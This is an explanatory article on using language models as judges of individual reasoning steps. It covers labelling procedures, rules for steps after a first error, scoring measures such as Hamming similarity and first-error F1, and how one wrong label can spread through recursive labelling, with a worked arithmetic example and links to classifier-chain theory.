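# Language models as judges of reasoning steps: labelling in sequence and how errors spread

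## Reasoning steps, labels and the ways a model can assign them

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, usually work through a hard problem in writing before they answer. Researchers call this writing a chain of thought. A reader can divide it into numbered statements or calculations, called steps, and give each step a label of correct or incorrect. Human experts can label steps, but they are slow and expensive, so researchers often give the job to a language model, called a judge, which is sometimes the same model that wrote the solution.

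What counts as one step is partly a choice. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) told the models solving the problems to number their steps and put one logical operation in each. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built *ProcessBench*, a collection of 3,400 mathematics solutions in which experts marked the earliest error. They first split the solutions at blank lines, but this broke some into fragments and left whole arguments as single steps in others, so they had a language model redo the breaks.

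### The egg problem

GSM8K, a standard collection of school arithmetic problems, contains one about duck eggs, which Kim, Falet and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning*, use in their prompts. A woman's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each. How much does she earn a day? The right answer is 9 × 2 = $18. Suppose a model writes this instead:

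1. The ducks lay 16 eggs.
2. After breakfast, 16 − 3 = 12 eggs remain.
3. After baking, 12 − 4 = 8 eggs remain.
4. She earns 8 × 2 = $16.
5. The price per egg is $2.

Only step 2 contains a new mistake, since 16 − 3 is 13. Steps 3 and 4 carry an inherited error because they do correct arithmetic on a wrong number. Step 5 repeats a fact from the problem and doesn't depend on the earlier steps. Researchers disagree over how to label steps 3 and 4. The calculations in this example count a step as correct if it follows from the problem and the steps before it, so the reference labels are correct, incorrect, correct, correct, correct.

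### Right answers with wrong steps

The error in step 2 makes the final answer wrong, but a second error could have cancelled it out. If step 3 had read 12 − 4 = 9, the model would have reached the correct answer of $18.

Solutions with right final answers often contain wrong steps, especially on harder problems. Zheng and colleagues studied such solutions from open models of 2024. Experts found a wrong step in 3.5% of them on GSM8K, 18.8% on a harder set called MATH, and 32.2% and 51.8% on two sets of olympiad-level problems. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Right Is Not Enough*, gave 146 competition problems to two models trained with rewards for right answers. The models answered 80.1% correctly, but human graders found the reasoning sound in only 39.7%. On the problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the models got 13 answers right, but none of the 13 had sound reasoning.

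Newer models still reach right answers through false steps. Yeadon and colleagues collected 237 solutions to difficult physics questions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 154 with a right answer, 24 contained a false step, about one in six. One of the 24 was about whether a mute on a violin's bridge raises or lowers a certain resonance frequency. The mute lowers it by adding mass. The model correctly answered "down", but its reasoning was that the amplitude falls, which is a different quantity.

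These rates are hard to compare, partly because the graders were not equally strict. Guo, Yang and colleagues count guesses and logical gaps as unsound reasoning, whereas Yeadon and colleagues do not mark a plausible claim false just because it lacks a proof. Most of the 24 false steps were also fairly harmless. The model corrected some of them, others were side remarks or slips that happened not to affect the answer, and only two invalidated the argument for the answer.

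Outside mathematics, *GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) studied questions that a model must answer from supplied documents. Of the solutions with at least one step unsupported by the documents, 49.5% still reached the right answer. The paper drew its test cases from solutions on which automatic judges had disagreed, so the figure describes hard cases, not ordinary output.

Step labels can help people oversee AI systems. One proposal, chain-of-thought monitoring, has a model read another model's reasoning and flag problems. A monitor that can check only conclusions will pass every solution whose fault lies in the middle. Developers also want step labels for training. A reward for the final answer also rewards lucky guesses, and it is no use for proofs, which may have no final number to compare. A process reward model, which scores individual steps, can supply a finer signal. Shao, Luo and colleagues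 (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a judge to grade whole proofs and used its grades as the reward for a proof-writing model.

A judge can also help after training, when a model writes several answers and a program has to pick one. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) studies the case where the program keeps drawing new solutions until the judge accepts one.

### Four ways to assign the labels

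The simplest arrangement judges each step in a separate call and shows the judge none of its earlier labels. For step 3 the prompt might be:

```
[the egg problem]
Step 1: The ducks lay 16 eggs.
Step 2: 16 - 3 = 12 eggs remain.
Step 3: 12 - 4 = 8 eggs remain.
Taking steps 1 and 2 as correct, is step 3 correct?
```

A good judge returns "correct", because 12 − 4 is 8. Checking the whole solution takes five calls, which can run at the same time because none needs another's result. *Checking reasoning steps*, a programming tutorial from the AI research organisation Ought, works this way but gets a probability for each step from the model instead of a verdict. On a four-step problem about cookies, in which every step was right, the probabilities were 0.76, 0.57, 0.51 and 0.83. Their product is 0.18, so a correct solution can look doubtful just because it has several steps.

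Implementations differ in how much of the solution they show the judge. In their step-by-step condition, Yeadon and colleagues hide everything after the current step, to imitate a monitor watching a model at work. Guo, Yang and colleagues also show the later steps, so that the judge can see where the argument is heading, but tell it to decide only from what came before.

One-shot labelling puts the whole solution into a single prompt and takes all the labels from a single response:

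```
[the egg problem]
[steps 1 to 5]
Give one label for each step, in order.
```

The ideal response is the list "correct, incorrect, correct, correct, correct". Kim and colleagues call this format "Many2Many". ProcessBench uses a simpler format, in which the judge returns only the position of the first error, here 2, or a marker that there is no error.

Recursive labelling goes through the steps in order, as separate judging does, but writes each label into the prompts that follow. When the judge reaches step 3 it has this in front of it:

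```
[the egg problem]
Step 1: The ducks lay 16 eggs. Label: correct
Step 2: 16 - 3 = 12 eggs remain. Label: incorrect
Step 3: 12 - 4 = 8 eggs remain. Label:
```

The judge supplies the missing label, the program adds it to the text, appends step 4 and calls the judge again. Had the judge passed step 2, the word "correct" would stand beside the faulty subtraction in the prompts for steps 3, 4 and 5, and nothing in the procedure would send the judge back to reconsider it. Written out, the order is

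```
question, step 1, label 1, step 2, label 2, ..., step N, label N
```

so that the judge draws label k from the probability distribution

```
P(label k | question, steps 1 to k, labels 1 to k-1).
```

Kim and colleagues place the correct final answer directly after the question, which gives their judge evidence that a judge of a new problem would lack.

One-shot labelling does not fully free the judge from its own earlier labels. A language model writes its response from left to right, so when it writes the label for step 4, its labels for steps 1 to 3 are already in the response. The advantage of one-shot labelling is that the judge sees the later steps before it assigns any labels. Only judging each step separately removes the earlier labels altogether.

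In majority-vote labelling, the program sends the one-shot prompt M times, with enough sampling randomness that the responses differ, and keeps the most common label for each step. Kim and colleagues draw 50 sets of labels. Votes can also come from different models. In GRACE, three models labelled every solution, and all three agreed on 79.2% of steps.

Another version votes on the position of the first error. *Temporal Consistency for LLM Reasoning Process Error Identification* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses it as a baseline with five judges, and the position named by the most judges wins. Voting on the position and voting on each step can give different results. For example, the egg solution might receive five sets of labels: two mark only step 2 incorrect, one marks only step 3, one marks only step 4, and one marks nothing. No step is marked incorrect in more than two of the five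 sets, so a majority vote on each step passes the entire solution. A vote on the position picks step 2, which gets two votes, while step 3, step 4 and "no error" get one each.

The table gives the cost for a solution of N steps.

| Procedure | In view when the judge labels step k | Model calls | Egg solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | Steps 1 to k | N, in parallel | 5 |
| One-shot | All N steps, labels 1 to k − 1 | 1 | 1 |
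| Recursive | Steps 1 to k, labels 1 to k − 1 | N, one after another | 5 |
| Majority vote over one-shot label sets | As one-shot, within each set | M, in parallel | 50 if M = 50 |

A vote over recursive label sets would need M × N calls, or 250 here. The number of calls is only a rough measure of compute, because each recursive prompt repeats the earlier steps of the solution. Over five calls the judge reads 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 steps, compared with five in the one-shot prompt. The procedure that uses the most compute is not always the most accurate.

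### Whose solution, and whose error

When the same model writes a solution and labels its steps, the task is self-verification. Lu and colleagues distinguish this from judging the work of a related model, such as a smaller one in the same series, and from judging the work of a model from another family. Their judges give one verdict on a complete answer, but the distinction also applies to labelling steps. A model that wrote 16 − 3 = 12 may well make the same mistake when it checks the line. Shao and colleagues saw a similar problem before they trained to correct it. A model that wrote a proof and assessed it in the same response tended to call the proof correct even when a separate judge easily found flaws.

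Self-verification and recursive labelling are easy to confuse because in both a model reads its own earlier output. In self-verification it checks a solution it wrote, while in recursive labelling it reads labels it assigned earlier. The logic prompts of Kim and colleagues add to the confusion by tagging earlier labels "self verified", which means only that the judge assigned them. The solutions in their main comparison came from a puzzle generator or from another model, GPT-4.1, and the experimenters then planted errors in them.

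Errors can therefore spread in two places. One is the solution, where an error spreads when later steps rely on it. The 12 in step 2 leads to the 8 in step 3 and the $16 in step 4, whether or not anyone judges the solution. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes a larger case from real mathematics, in which a single sign error invalidated an argument in one AI-written paper and, with it, a construction that two other papers depended on.

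An error in the labels spreads when a wrong label makes the judge's later labels more likely to be wrong. Suppose a recursive judge marks step 1 incorrect, although the problem states that the ducks lay 16 eggs. That label then appears in all four remaining prompts and may lead the judge to reject step 5 as well, even though the price of an egg in step 5 doesn't depend on how many eggs the ducks lay. The two steps are linked only by the label, since no mistake in the solution connects them.

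When a judge mislabels two steps in one solution, the first error may have caused the second, but there are other possible explanations. Both steps may be hard, or the judge may have misread the problem in the same way on every call, which can also happen when it judges each step separately. An experimenter can test for a causal effect by changing the first label, keeping the rest of the prompt the same, and checking whether the later label changes.

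### Scoring a set of labels

Suppose a judge labels the egg solution correct, incorrect, incorrect, incorrect, correct. Hamming similarity is the share of steps on which the judge agrees with the reference labels. Write 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect, and the formula is

```
Hamming similarity = 1 - (|v1 - r1| + ... + |vN - rN|) / N
```

where v stands for the judge's labels and r for the reference. The judge differs from the reference on steps 3 and 4, so it scores 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. A judge that approved every step would score 0.8 without having found the mistake, which is why a Hamming figure means little unless one also knows what share of the steps were wrong.

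Exact match is stricter because a solution counts only if every label agrees with the reference. The egg solution therefore scores 0. If a judge labels four solutions and gets every label right on only one, its exact match is 1/4, or 0.25.

The first-error F1 score, which ProcessBench made a common measure, ignores everything after the earliest mistake. On flawed solutions the judge must name the exact first-error position; on flawless ones it must report no error. The score is the harmonic mean of the two accuracies. Take a judge that locates the first error in 6 of 10 flawed solutions and passes 9 of 10 flawless ones:

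```
F1 = 2 x 0.6 x 0.9 / (0.6 + 0.9) = 0.72
```

An ordinary average would give 0.75. The difference grows as the accuracies move apart. A judge that accepts every solution has accuracies of 0 and 1, so its F1 is 0, while the ordinary average is 0.5. On the egg solution, the judge that scored 0.6 for Hamming similarity and failed on exact match gets full credit under this measure, because it correctly placed the first error at step 2.

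Process reward models produce scores instead of labels, so comparing them with judges in this way requires a cut-off. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) treats the first step that scores below 0.5 as the error. Guo, Yang and colleagues also report an F1 score, but theirs combines precision and recall for classifying whole solutions as sound or unsound. A judge can therefore do well on it without finding the faulty step.

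## Which label a step should get after an earlier mistake

The reference labels used so far count steps 3 and 4 of the egg solution as correct. That is only one of at least five rules that researchers apply to such steps, depending on what they need the labels for. With C for correct and I for incorrect, the rules give these labels:

| Annotation rule | Egg solution, steps 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| Judge only the step's own inference | C, I, C, C, C |
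| Reject a step if any of its premises is wrong | C, I, I, I, C |
| Reject everything after the first error | C, I, I, I, I |
| Report only the first error | 2 |
| Discard everything after the first error | C, I |

All five agree that the solution goes wrong at step 2. They differ only over what comes after it.

### The inference and its premises

Judging only the inference in each step keeps the number of "incorrect" labels close to the number of separate mistakes, which helps someone who wants to repair the solution. *BioPRM* (2026), a verifier for laboratory protocols, works roughly this way. An early error does not automatically make the unchanged steps after it wrong. The drawback is that step 4 is labelled "correct" even though its claim that the woman earns $16 is false.

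Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025) avoid this by using three labels in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*. A step is correct if it contains no mistake and its premises are correct. It is a native error if it contains a mistake of its own, such as a miscalculation. It is an accumulation error if it is valid but at least one of its premises is wrong, as with the inherited error in the egg example.

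To apply these definitions, a model first identifies the premises of each step, the smallest set of earlier steps from which a reader could verify it. Step 3 of the egg solution has step 2 as its premise, step 4 has step 3, and step 5 has none because the price comes from the problem. The model then checks each step for native errors, testing the calculation by itself and the logic against the premises. Finally, a program follows the links between steps and marks every valid step with a bad premise as an inherited error. The program must also count inherited errors as bad premises, or step 4 would pass, since its only premise, 12 − 4 = 8, contains no mistake of its own.

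This last stage is mechanical, so it also passes on the judge's mistakes. If the judge misses the subtraction error in step 2, the program treats the premises of steps 3 and 4 as sound and clears both steps, so all three labels are wrong.

*Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) divides native errors into ungrounded and invalid steps. In its example, a solution miscopies the equation x/(3x − 7) = 2/5 as x/(3x − 7) = 3/5. That step is ungrounded because it contradicts the problem. The next step turns the miscopied equation into 5x = 9x − 20, which is invalid because the last number should be 21. The solution then correctly derives x = 5 from 5x = 9x − 20, which is a propagated error. The paper classes all three steps as unsound. With only two labels, its rule and that of Mukherjee and colleagues both mark steps 2, 3 and 4 of the egg solution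 as incorrect and step 5 as correct.

### Rejecting everything after the first error

Tracing premises takes work, so many datasets simply treat every step after the first mistake as incorrect. Li, Lin and colleagues (2022) did this in *Making Large Language Models Better Reasoners with Step-Aware Verifier* to produce training labels automatically. They sampled many solutions to each problem and separated those with the right answer from those with a wrong one. A program then checked whether each step in a wrong solution matched a step in any of the right ones. It labelled the first step without a match, and every step after it, as incorrect.

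For arithmetic problems, the program compares intermediate results, which can lead it to mark the wrong step as the first error. If one of the correct egg solutions subtracts the eggs used for baking first, it computes 16 − 4 = 12 and then 12 − 3 = 9. Because 12 now appears in a correct solution, the program would accept the faulty step 2 and place the first error at step 3, where the 8 appears.

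For a baseline model in *AutoPRM* (2024), human annotators looked for the first significant error and marked the later steps incorrect. A significant error could be a false step or one that had to be revised before the solution could reach the right answer.

*Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) notes that earlier work had no formal definition of a correct step, and proposes that a step is correct if at least one solution containing it reaches the right answer. Taken literally, this would pass step 2 of the egg solution, because a second mistake could still cancel the first. The paper rejects all steps after an incorrect one, while granting that a later step need not depend on every earlier step. It justifies this by arguing that, in the ideal case, the choice doesn't affect the score of the whole solution. That is reasonable for ranking complete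 solutions, since one incorrect step is enough to fail a solution, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know which steps to trust.

The rule is still in use. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) applied it to 10,634 mathematical proofs. A model wrote each proof in ordinary sentences and paired every sentence with code for Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. The rule labels sentences before the first failure in Lean as correct and the rest as incorrect.

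Lean sometimes rejects code for formal reasons even though the mathematics is correct. A second model filters out some of these cases but misses many. Claude Opus 5 reread 60 steps from the two most common classes of mathematical error, without seeing the labels, and judged 26 sound. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues attribute this mostly to correct steps whose Lean code had failed. Each such false alarm also causes every later step of the proof to be labelled incorrect, so labelling errors spread through the training data before any judge is trained on it.

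Their training reward shows what the rule teaches. It multiplies the share of correct steps that the verifier accepts by the share of incorrect steps that it flags, gives this product a weight of 0.7, and adds 0.3 if the overall verdict is right. One of their proofs makes an unjustified claim in step 5 and ends at step 6, so both steps count as incorrect. A verifier that flags only step 5, where the mistake is, earns

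```
0.7 x 1 x 1/2 + 0.3 = 0.65
```

and it would earn the same 0.65 for flagging only step 6.

### Stopping at the first error

Other researchers don't label the later steps at all. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) introduced PRM800K, a set of 800,000 human step labels that many later projects have trained on. Annotators labelled steps as positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for steps that were technically valid but misleading or unhelpful. The researchers trained only on labels up to the first incorrect step.

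They stopped labelling at the first mistake to make a fair comparison with feedback on final answers. For a wrong solution, step labels then added only the location of the first mistake. Stopping there also kept labelling costs down, because without an answer key, an annotator has to find the first mistake anyway to decide whether a solution is correct.

In the second phase of collecting PRM800K, annotators stopped at the first error in each solution, and the solutions in that phase's test set end there. A judge could find the error in such a solution by choosing the last step. Zheng and colleagues therefore counted only 90 complete solutions from PRM800K when they compared ProcessBench with older test sets.

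ProcessBench includes complete solutions, but the task is only to find the first error. Zheng and colleagues consider labels for later steps ambiguous because of cases like steps 3 and 4 of the egg solution. Their expert annotators often disagreed even about the first error. The team discarded about 30% of all solutions, mostly because no three out of five annotators agreed. Among the flawed solutions they kept, the first three annotators all agreed on 66.7% of the GSM8K cases and 47.8% of those in one olympiad-level set.

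Direct evidence shows that the steps after an error are the hard ones to label. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues, 2026) studies whether a model's internal computations reveal its errors, which required clean labels. Four of the researchers labelled about 700 steps from logic and arithmetic problems, with at least two people on each step. They agreed on 87.3% of steps, but Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by chance, was only 0.42. Between the human consensus and a language model, it was 0.26. Kappa tends to be low when one label is rare, as "incorrect" was here, but the vast majority of the disagreements were on steps after a first error.

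One of their examples asks for the value of

```
not ((False or (True and False)) or (True or False))
```

which is False. In step 2 the model drops a pair of brackets, so that "not" applies only to the first half of the expression. It then works out, quite correctly, that not False is True and that True or True is True. The logic is fine, but it belongs to a different expression.

Zhao and colleagues removed this ambiguity by cutting off each solution after its first error. The drawback is that each solution can contribute at most one incorrect step, and only 6.6% of the steps in their GSM8K data are incorrect. The rule would also discard step 5 of the egg solution, even though nobody disputes that step.

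### Solutions that backtrack

Rejecting or discarding the steps after a mistake does more harm when the model later recovers, as models that reason at length often do. Yang, He and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Beyond the First Error*, in which a model has to find which of five runners had the second-highest average speed. In step 5 the model inverts the division 4 / 2.5 and gives Briana a speed of 0.625 instead of 1.6. In steps 6 and 7 it ranks the runners using that figure and puts Carla second. In step 8 it checks the figures but repeats the inverted division. In step 9 it finds the error, since 4 / 2.5 can't be less than 1, and in steps 10 and 11 it confirms the right answer, Briana.

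Yang and colleagues propose two rules for such solutions. Under *error propagation*, a step that builds on earlier errors, without correcting them or starting a new approach, is incorrect. Under *error cessation*, a step that corrects the earlier mistake or introduces a new, error-free approach is correct. On the running problem the rules compare like this:

```
Step                         1  2  3  4  5  6  7  8  9  10 11
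Own inference only           C  C  C  C  I  C  C  I  C  C  C
Everything after the error   C  C  C  C  I  I  I  I  I  I  I
Propagation and cessation    C  C  C  C  I  I  I  I  C  C  C
```

The second row marks the correction as wrong along with the mistake. Truncation would remove the correction from the data, so a verifier trained on the remainder would have no examples of corrections. Tracing premises gives the same labels as the bottom row, because step 9 uses the original distances and times from the problem.

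The two approaches differ on the egg solution. Step 5 doesn't build on the error, correct it or offer a new approach, so neither rule as defined in the paper covers it. The prompt that Yang and colleagues gave their judge is stricter. Under it, a step scores 0 whenever an earlier step is wrong and the current one brings no correction or new idea, so step 5, which restates the price, would score 0. The prompt also has a separate rule for the last step, which scores 1 if the final answer matches the reference and 0 if it doesn't.

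These rules are hard to apply. When human checkers assessed both the label and the stated reason, they accepted 96.3% of judgements from o1, OpenAI's 2024 reasoning model, but only 66.8% of those from GPT-4o.

Yang and colleagues tested three existing process reward models on solutions with right answers, then used their own labels to train a verifier. The three models accepted 98%, 93% and 79% of solutions without any wrong step, but only 88%, 59% and 27% of solutions with a corrected mistake. Some of that drop may come from the way step scores are combined into a verdict. Lightman and colleagues, for instance, multiply the probabilities that the steps are correct, so a model that rightly flags an abandoned step will lower the score of the whole solution.

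### Two rules in one prompt

A prompt can also contain two rules that can conflict. In one 2026 prompt for one-shot labelling, the judge must assess each step independently and also reject any later step that depends on a wrong one. For step 3 of the egg solution, the first rule points to "correct" and the second to "incorrect".

A judge can reconcile them by checking the inference first and then the premises. The label for step 3 then depends on the label for step 2. If the judge wrongly rejects step 1, it must also reject steps 2, 3 and 4 to follow the instructions, and its labels for steps 3 and 4 will match the premise-based reference by luck.

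### What the rule does to a score

A judge that flags only step 2 of the egg solution has a Hamming similarity of 1.0 if the reference labels assess each inference by itself, 0.6 if steps with wrong premises are also labelled wrong, and 0.4 if every step after the error is labelled wrong. A judge that approves all five steps would score 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2. The judge that misses the error therefore scores higher under the first rule than the judge that catches it scores under either of the other two.

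The rules also differ in how much one label reveals about later ones, which matters for recursive labelling. If every step after the first error counts as incorrect, a judge that sees one true "incorrect" label can copy it to the end of the solution without reading another step. Exact match then measures only whether the judge found the first error, because that position determines all the other labels. With premise-based labels, an "incorrect" on step 2 determines the labels for steps 3 and 4 but not step 5. If each label covers only the step's own inference, earlier labels don't determine later ones, though they may still be useful hints, since a solver that has made one mistake may be more likely to make another.

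Truncated data go to the other extreme. Every step before the last is correct, so the earlier labels never vary. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) points out that if each step has the same chance p of being wrong, the first-error position follows a geometric distribution:

```
P(first error at step t) = (1 - p)^(t-1) x p
```

With p = 0.1, the probability that the first error is at step 3 is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081. The chance that the next step is wrong is still 0.1, however many correct steps came before it.

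Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had to allow for such differences when they tested their verifier on PRMBench, another collection of labelled solutions. They had told every model to reject all steps after an error, but PRMBench's default score treats only the erroneous steps themselves as incorrect, so it would have penalised the models for following the instruction. The researchers scored the first error instead.

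Even that does not make datasets fully comparable, because they can define errors differently. On the LeanPRM test set, a verifier trained on the Lean labels got every step right in 74.7% of proofs, against 60.3% for the same model trained on PRM800K. On ProcessBench, the model trained on PRM800K did better, with an F1 score of 83.0 against 74.9. The treatment of steps after the first error can't explain this reversal, since ProcessBench ignores them. One possible reason is that LeanPRM can reject a true step for lack of justification, whereas ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the solution's validity.

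## Theory: how one wrong label affects the next

A recursive judge makes each label final before it reads the next step. This can produce a poor set of labels even if every probability the judge assigns is accurate. If a wrong label also distorts the judge's later probabilities, the damage grows with the length of the solution. Both effects occur in much simpler classifiers, and researchers developed most of the theory for those.

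### Recursive labelling as greedy choice

Write 1 for "correct", 0 for "incorrect", and S for the problem together with its solution. The chain rule of probability splits the probability of a complete set of labels into one factor per label. For three steps it reads

```
P(v1, v2, v3 | S) = P(v1 | S) x P(v2 | S, v1) x P(v3 | S, v1, v2)
```

A recursive judge works through these factors one call at a time. A setting called temperature controls how often the program picks the less probable label. Kim and colleagues set it to 0.01 for recursive labelling, so their program almost always took the more probable one. This is greedy decoding, in which the judge takes the more probable label at each step and never goes back. The egg solution has 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 possible sets of labels, and a greedy judge builds only one of them.

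One-shot labelling at low temperature is also greedy, since it too produces labels one after another. But for a recursive judge, S contains only the steps read so far. The judge's factors still multiply to a proper probability distribution, but it can differ from the one the same judge would give after reading all the steps.

Some verifiers use the chain rule without greedily choosing a label for each step. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) scores a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step is correct given that all earlier steps are correct. The product is the probability that every step is correct. Because the verifier doesn't commit to any labels, a wrong label can't affect how it judges later steps.

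### Two steps, three different answers

Suppose a judge has two steps to label and assigns these probabilities, all of them accurate:

| Step 1 | Step 2 | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

Step 1 is correct with probability 0.27 + 0.33 = 0.60, so the greedy judge labels it 1. Given that label, step 2 is correct with probability 0.27 / 0.60 = 0.45, so the judge labels it 0. The result, (1,0), has probability 0.33. The most probable pair of labels is (0,1), at 0.40, but the judge ruled it out with its first label.

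A third set, (1,1), is the best choice for Hamming similarity. Step 2 is correct with probability 0.27 + 0.40 = 0.67, so a judge that picks the likelier label for each step separately outputs (1,1).

| Rule | Labels | Chance of an exact match | Expected Hamming similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy choice | (1,0) | 0.33 | 0.465 |
| Most probable complete set | (0,1) | 0.40 | 0.535 |
| Most probable label for each step | (1,1) | 0.27 | 0.635 |

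The greedy labels are correct with probability 0.60 on step 1 and 0.33 on step 2. Their average accuracy is therefore 0.465, lower than the 0.5 expected from tossing a coin for each step.

The pattern holds for any number of steps. Dembczyński, Waegeman and Hüllermeier explain in *An Analysis of Chaining in Multi-Label Classification* that choosing the most probable complete set of labels maximises expected exact match, while choosing the most probable label for each step maximises expected Hamming similarity. A judge that reports only the position of the first error should add up the probabilities of the label sets for each position and report the position with the highest total. Here the totals are 0.40 for step 1, 0.33 for step 2 and 0.27 for no error, so the judge should report step 1, whereas the greedy labels put the first error at step 2.

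Greedy choice is best seen as a quick attempt to find the most probable set of labels. Dembczyński and colleagues calculate that, even when all the probabilities are accurate, it can reduce the chance of an exact match on N labels by up to 1/2 − 1/2^N, which is 0.25 for two steps and 0.47 for five. The largest possible loss in Hamming similarity approaches 1 as the number of labels grows.

These are extreme cases. *Asymptotic consistency and order specification for logistic classifier chains in multi-label learning* (Teisseyre, 2016) gives a two-label example in which the greedy set has a probability of 0.30 and the best set 0.36. Greedy choice finds the best set, and all three rules in the table give the same answer, if one set of labels has at least half of the total probability or if the labels are independent once the judge has read the solution. Otherwise a program can search over complete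 sets of labels, but this takes more computation.

### When a wrong label makes the next one worse

In the two-step example the judge's probabilities were accurate, and the only fault was in how it used them. Now suppose that a wrong label also misleads the judge. Let it mislabel a step with probability a if its previous label was right and with probability b if its previous label was wrong. If e(k) is the chance that label k is wrong, then

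```
e(k+1) = a x (1 - e(k)) + b x e(k)
       = a + (b - a) x e(k)
```

The first label has no predecessor, so e(1) = a. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.9, the error rate is 0.10 at step 1, 0.18 at step 2, 0.24 at step 3 and 0.45 at step 10. In a very long solution, it would level off at a / (1 − b + a) = 0.5. Over ten steps, the judge agrees with the reference on about 68% of the labels. If its error rate stayed at 0.1 regardless of its previous label, it would agree on 90%.

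Exact match is the same for both judges, at 0.9^10 = 0.35. A completely correct set contains no wrong label, so its probability doesn't depend on b. An experimenter who reports only exact match would therefore miss this kind of spreading.

These figures are illustrative, not measured. The model is also simplified, because it includes only the effect of the previous label, while a recursive prompt contains all the earlier ones. To estimate b, an experimenter has to change the previous label deliberately, as in the causal test described above.

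The same equation shows how earlier labels could help. Suppose a right label reduces the error rate on the next step to a = 0.06, while a wrong one raises it to b = 0.5. Agreement over ten steps stays at 0.90, but exact match rises from 0.35 to 0.94^10 = 0.54. The judge makes about as many mistakes as before, but they are concentrated in fewer solutions.

*On label dependence and loss minimization in multi-label classification* (Dembczyński, Waegeman and colleagues, 2012) gives a two-label version of this effect. Each predicted label has a 0.9 chance of being right. The probability that both are right is 0.81 if the errors are independent and 0.90 if they always occur together. Hamming similarity is 0.9 in both cases.

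### Spreading that the annotation rule requires

A wrong label can also affect later labels without impairing the judge's reasoning. In a correct version of the egg solution, 13 eggs remain after breakfast, 9 remain after baking, and the woman earns $18. Suppose the judge wrongly rejects step 2, 16 − 3 = 13, but makes no other mistake.

If each label covers only the step's own inference, the judge accepts the other four steps and its Hamming similarity is 0.8. If a step with a wrong premise counts as wrong, the judge must also reject step 3, which uses the 13, and step 4, which uses the 9. One misjudged premise then leads to three wrong labels, and the score drops to 0.4. If everything after the first error counts as wrong, the judge must also reject step 5, and the score drops to 0.2.

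The judge followed its instructions perfectly after step 2. Under the premise rule, the number of wrong labels in a correct solution is one plus the number of steps that depend, directly or indirectly, on the misjudged step. Wrongly rejecting step 5 would have produced only one wrong label, because no other step depends on the price statement.

Agreement falls further when the chain of dependent steps is longer. Suppose every step of a flawless ten-step solution builds on the one before, and a judge wrongly rejects 10% of the steps it examines on their merits. If the judge must reject every step after its first rejection (b = 1), it agrees with the reference on 0.59 of the labels, compared with 0.90 if it assesses each inference by itself. Exact match is again 0.35 under both rules.

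A run of wrong labels may occur because earlier labels biased the judge, or only because the judge consistently applied the rule it was given. Researchers who find such a run therefore need to check the judge's instructions.

### Classifier chains

Researchers met the problem earlier in multi-label classification, where a program gives each item several yes-or-no labels. For instance, a piece of music can be both sad and quiet. The simplest method trains a separate classifier for each label. A classifier chain puts the classifiers in order and gives each one the earlier labels as extra inputs.

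During training, each classifier after the first receives the true earlier labels as inputs. A new item has no true labels yet, so the classifier receives the earlier classifiers' predictions instead. *Rectifying Classifier Chains for Multi-Label Classification* (Senge, del Coz and Hüllermeier, 2019) examines what happens when a classifier trained on accurate labels receives some wrong ones. If each label is wrong with probability 0.1, independently of the others, the tenth classifier receives nine correct labels only 0.9^9 ≈ 39% of the time.

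To test whether this does harm, Senge and colleagues trained chains with 500 random label orders and compared the error at each position with that of separate classifiers. On two of the three standard data sets they used, the chain did worse from the start, and the gap widened towards the end. On the third, it did better at the first positions and worse later. Averaging over random orders keeps a hard label from always falling at the same position.

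They also generated artificial data with controlled dependence between labels. With weak dependence, chains were already worse than separate classifiers at five labels. Stronger dependence makes correct labels more useful for predicting later ones, but also makes errors more misleading. With strong dependence, chains had an advantage for small and moderate numbers of labels but lost it beyond 15.

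#### Training on guessed labels

Senge and colleagues propose nested stacking as a remedy, which keeps the chain but trains each classifier on its predecessors' predictions instead of the true labels, so that training resembles use. Ideally, those predictions come from classifiers that were not trained on the item being predicted. The researchers skipped this for speed, after finding that it made little difference.

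Nested stacking had a significantly lower Hamming error than ordinary chains on eight of 11 data sets and a higher one on two. On exact match, it had one significant improvement and six losses. For a data set on yeast genes, the share of correct labels rose from 77.6% to 79.3%, but the share of examples with every label correct fell from 19.0% to 15.3%. Training on predicted labels makes a classifier more robust to mistakes, but the noise in those labels makes it harder to learn how one label relates to the next.

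The other remedy replaces the predicted set of labels with the most similar set that occurs in the training data. This improved almost every result. It would suit step labels under the rule that rejects every step after the first error, because only 11 of the 1,024 possible sets of labels for a ten-step solution follow that rule. A program could replace any invalid set with the most similar valid one.

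#### Order and ensembles

The chain rule holds for any order of the labels, but the order matters in practice because the classifiers only estimate the probabilities and the program usually chooses greedily. In *Classifier Chains*, Read, Pfahringer and colleagues (2019) tried different orders on a music dataset with six emotion labels and found that swapping just the last two could change the accuracy considerably. One common approach puts the easy labels first so that fewer errors enter the chain early, though a label that is hard to predict may still be a useful input for others.

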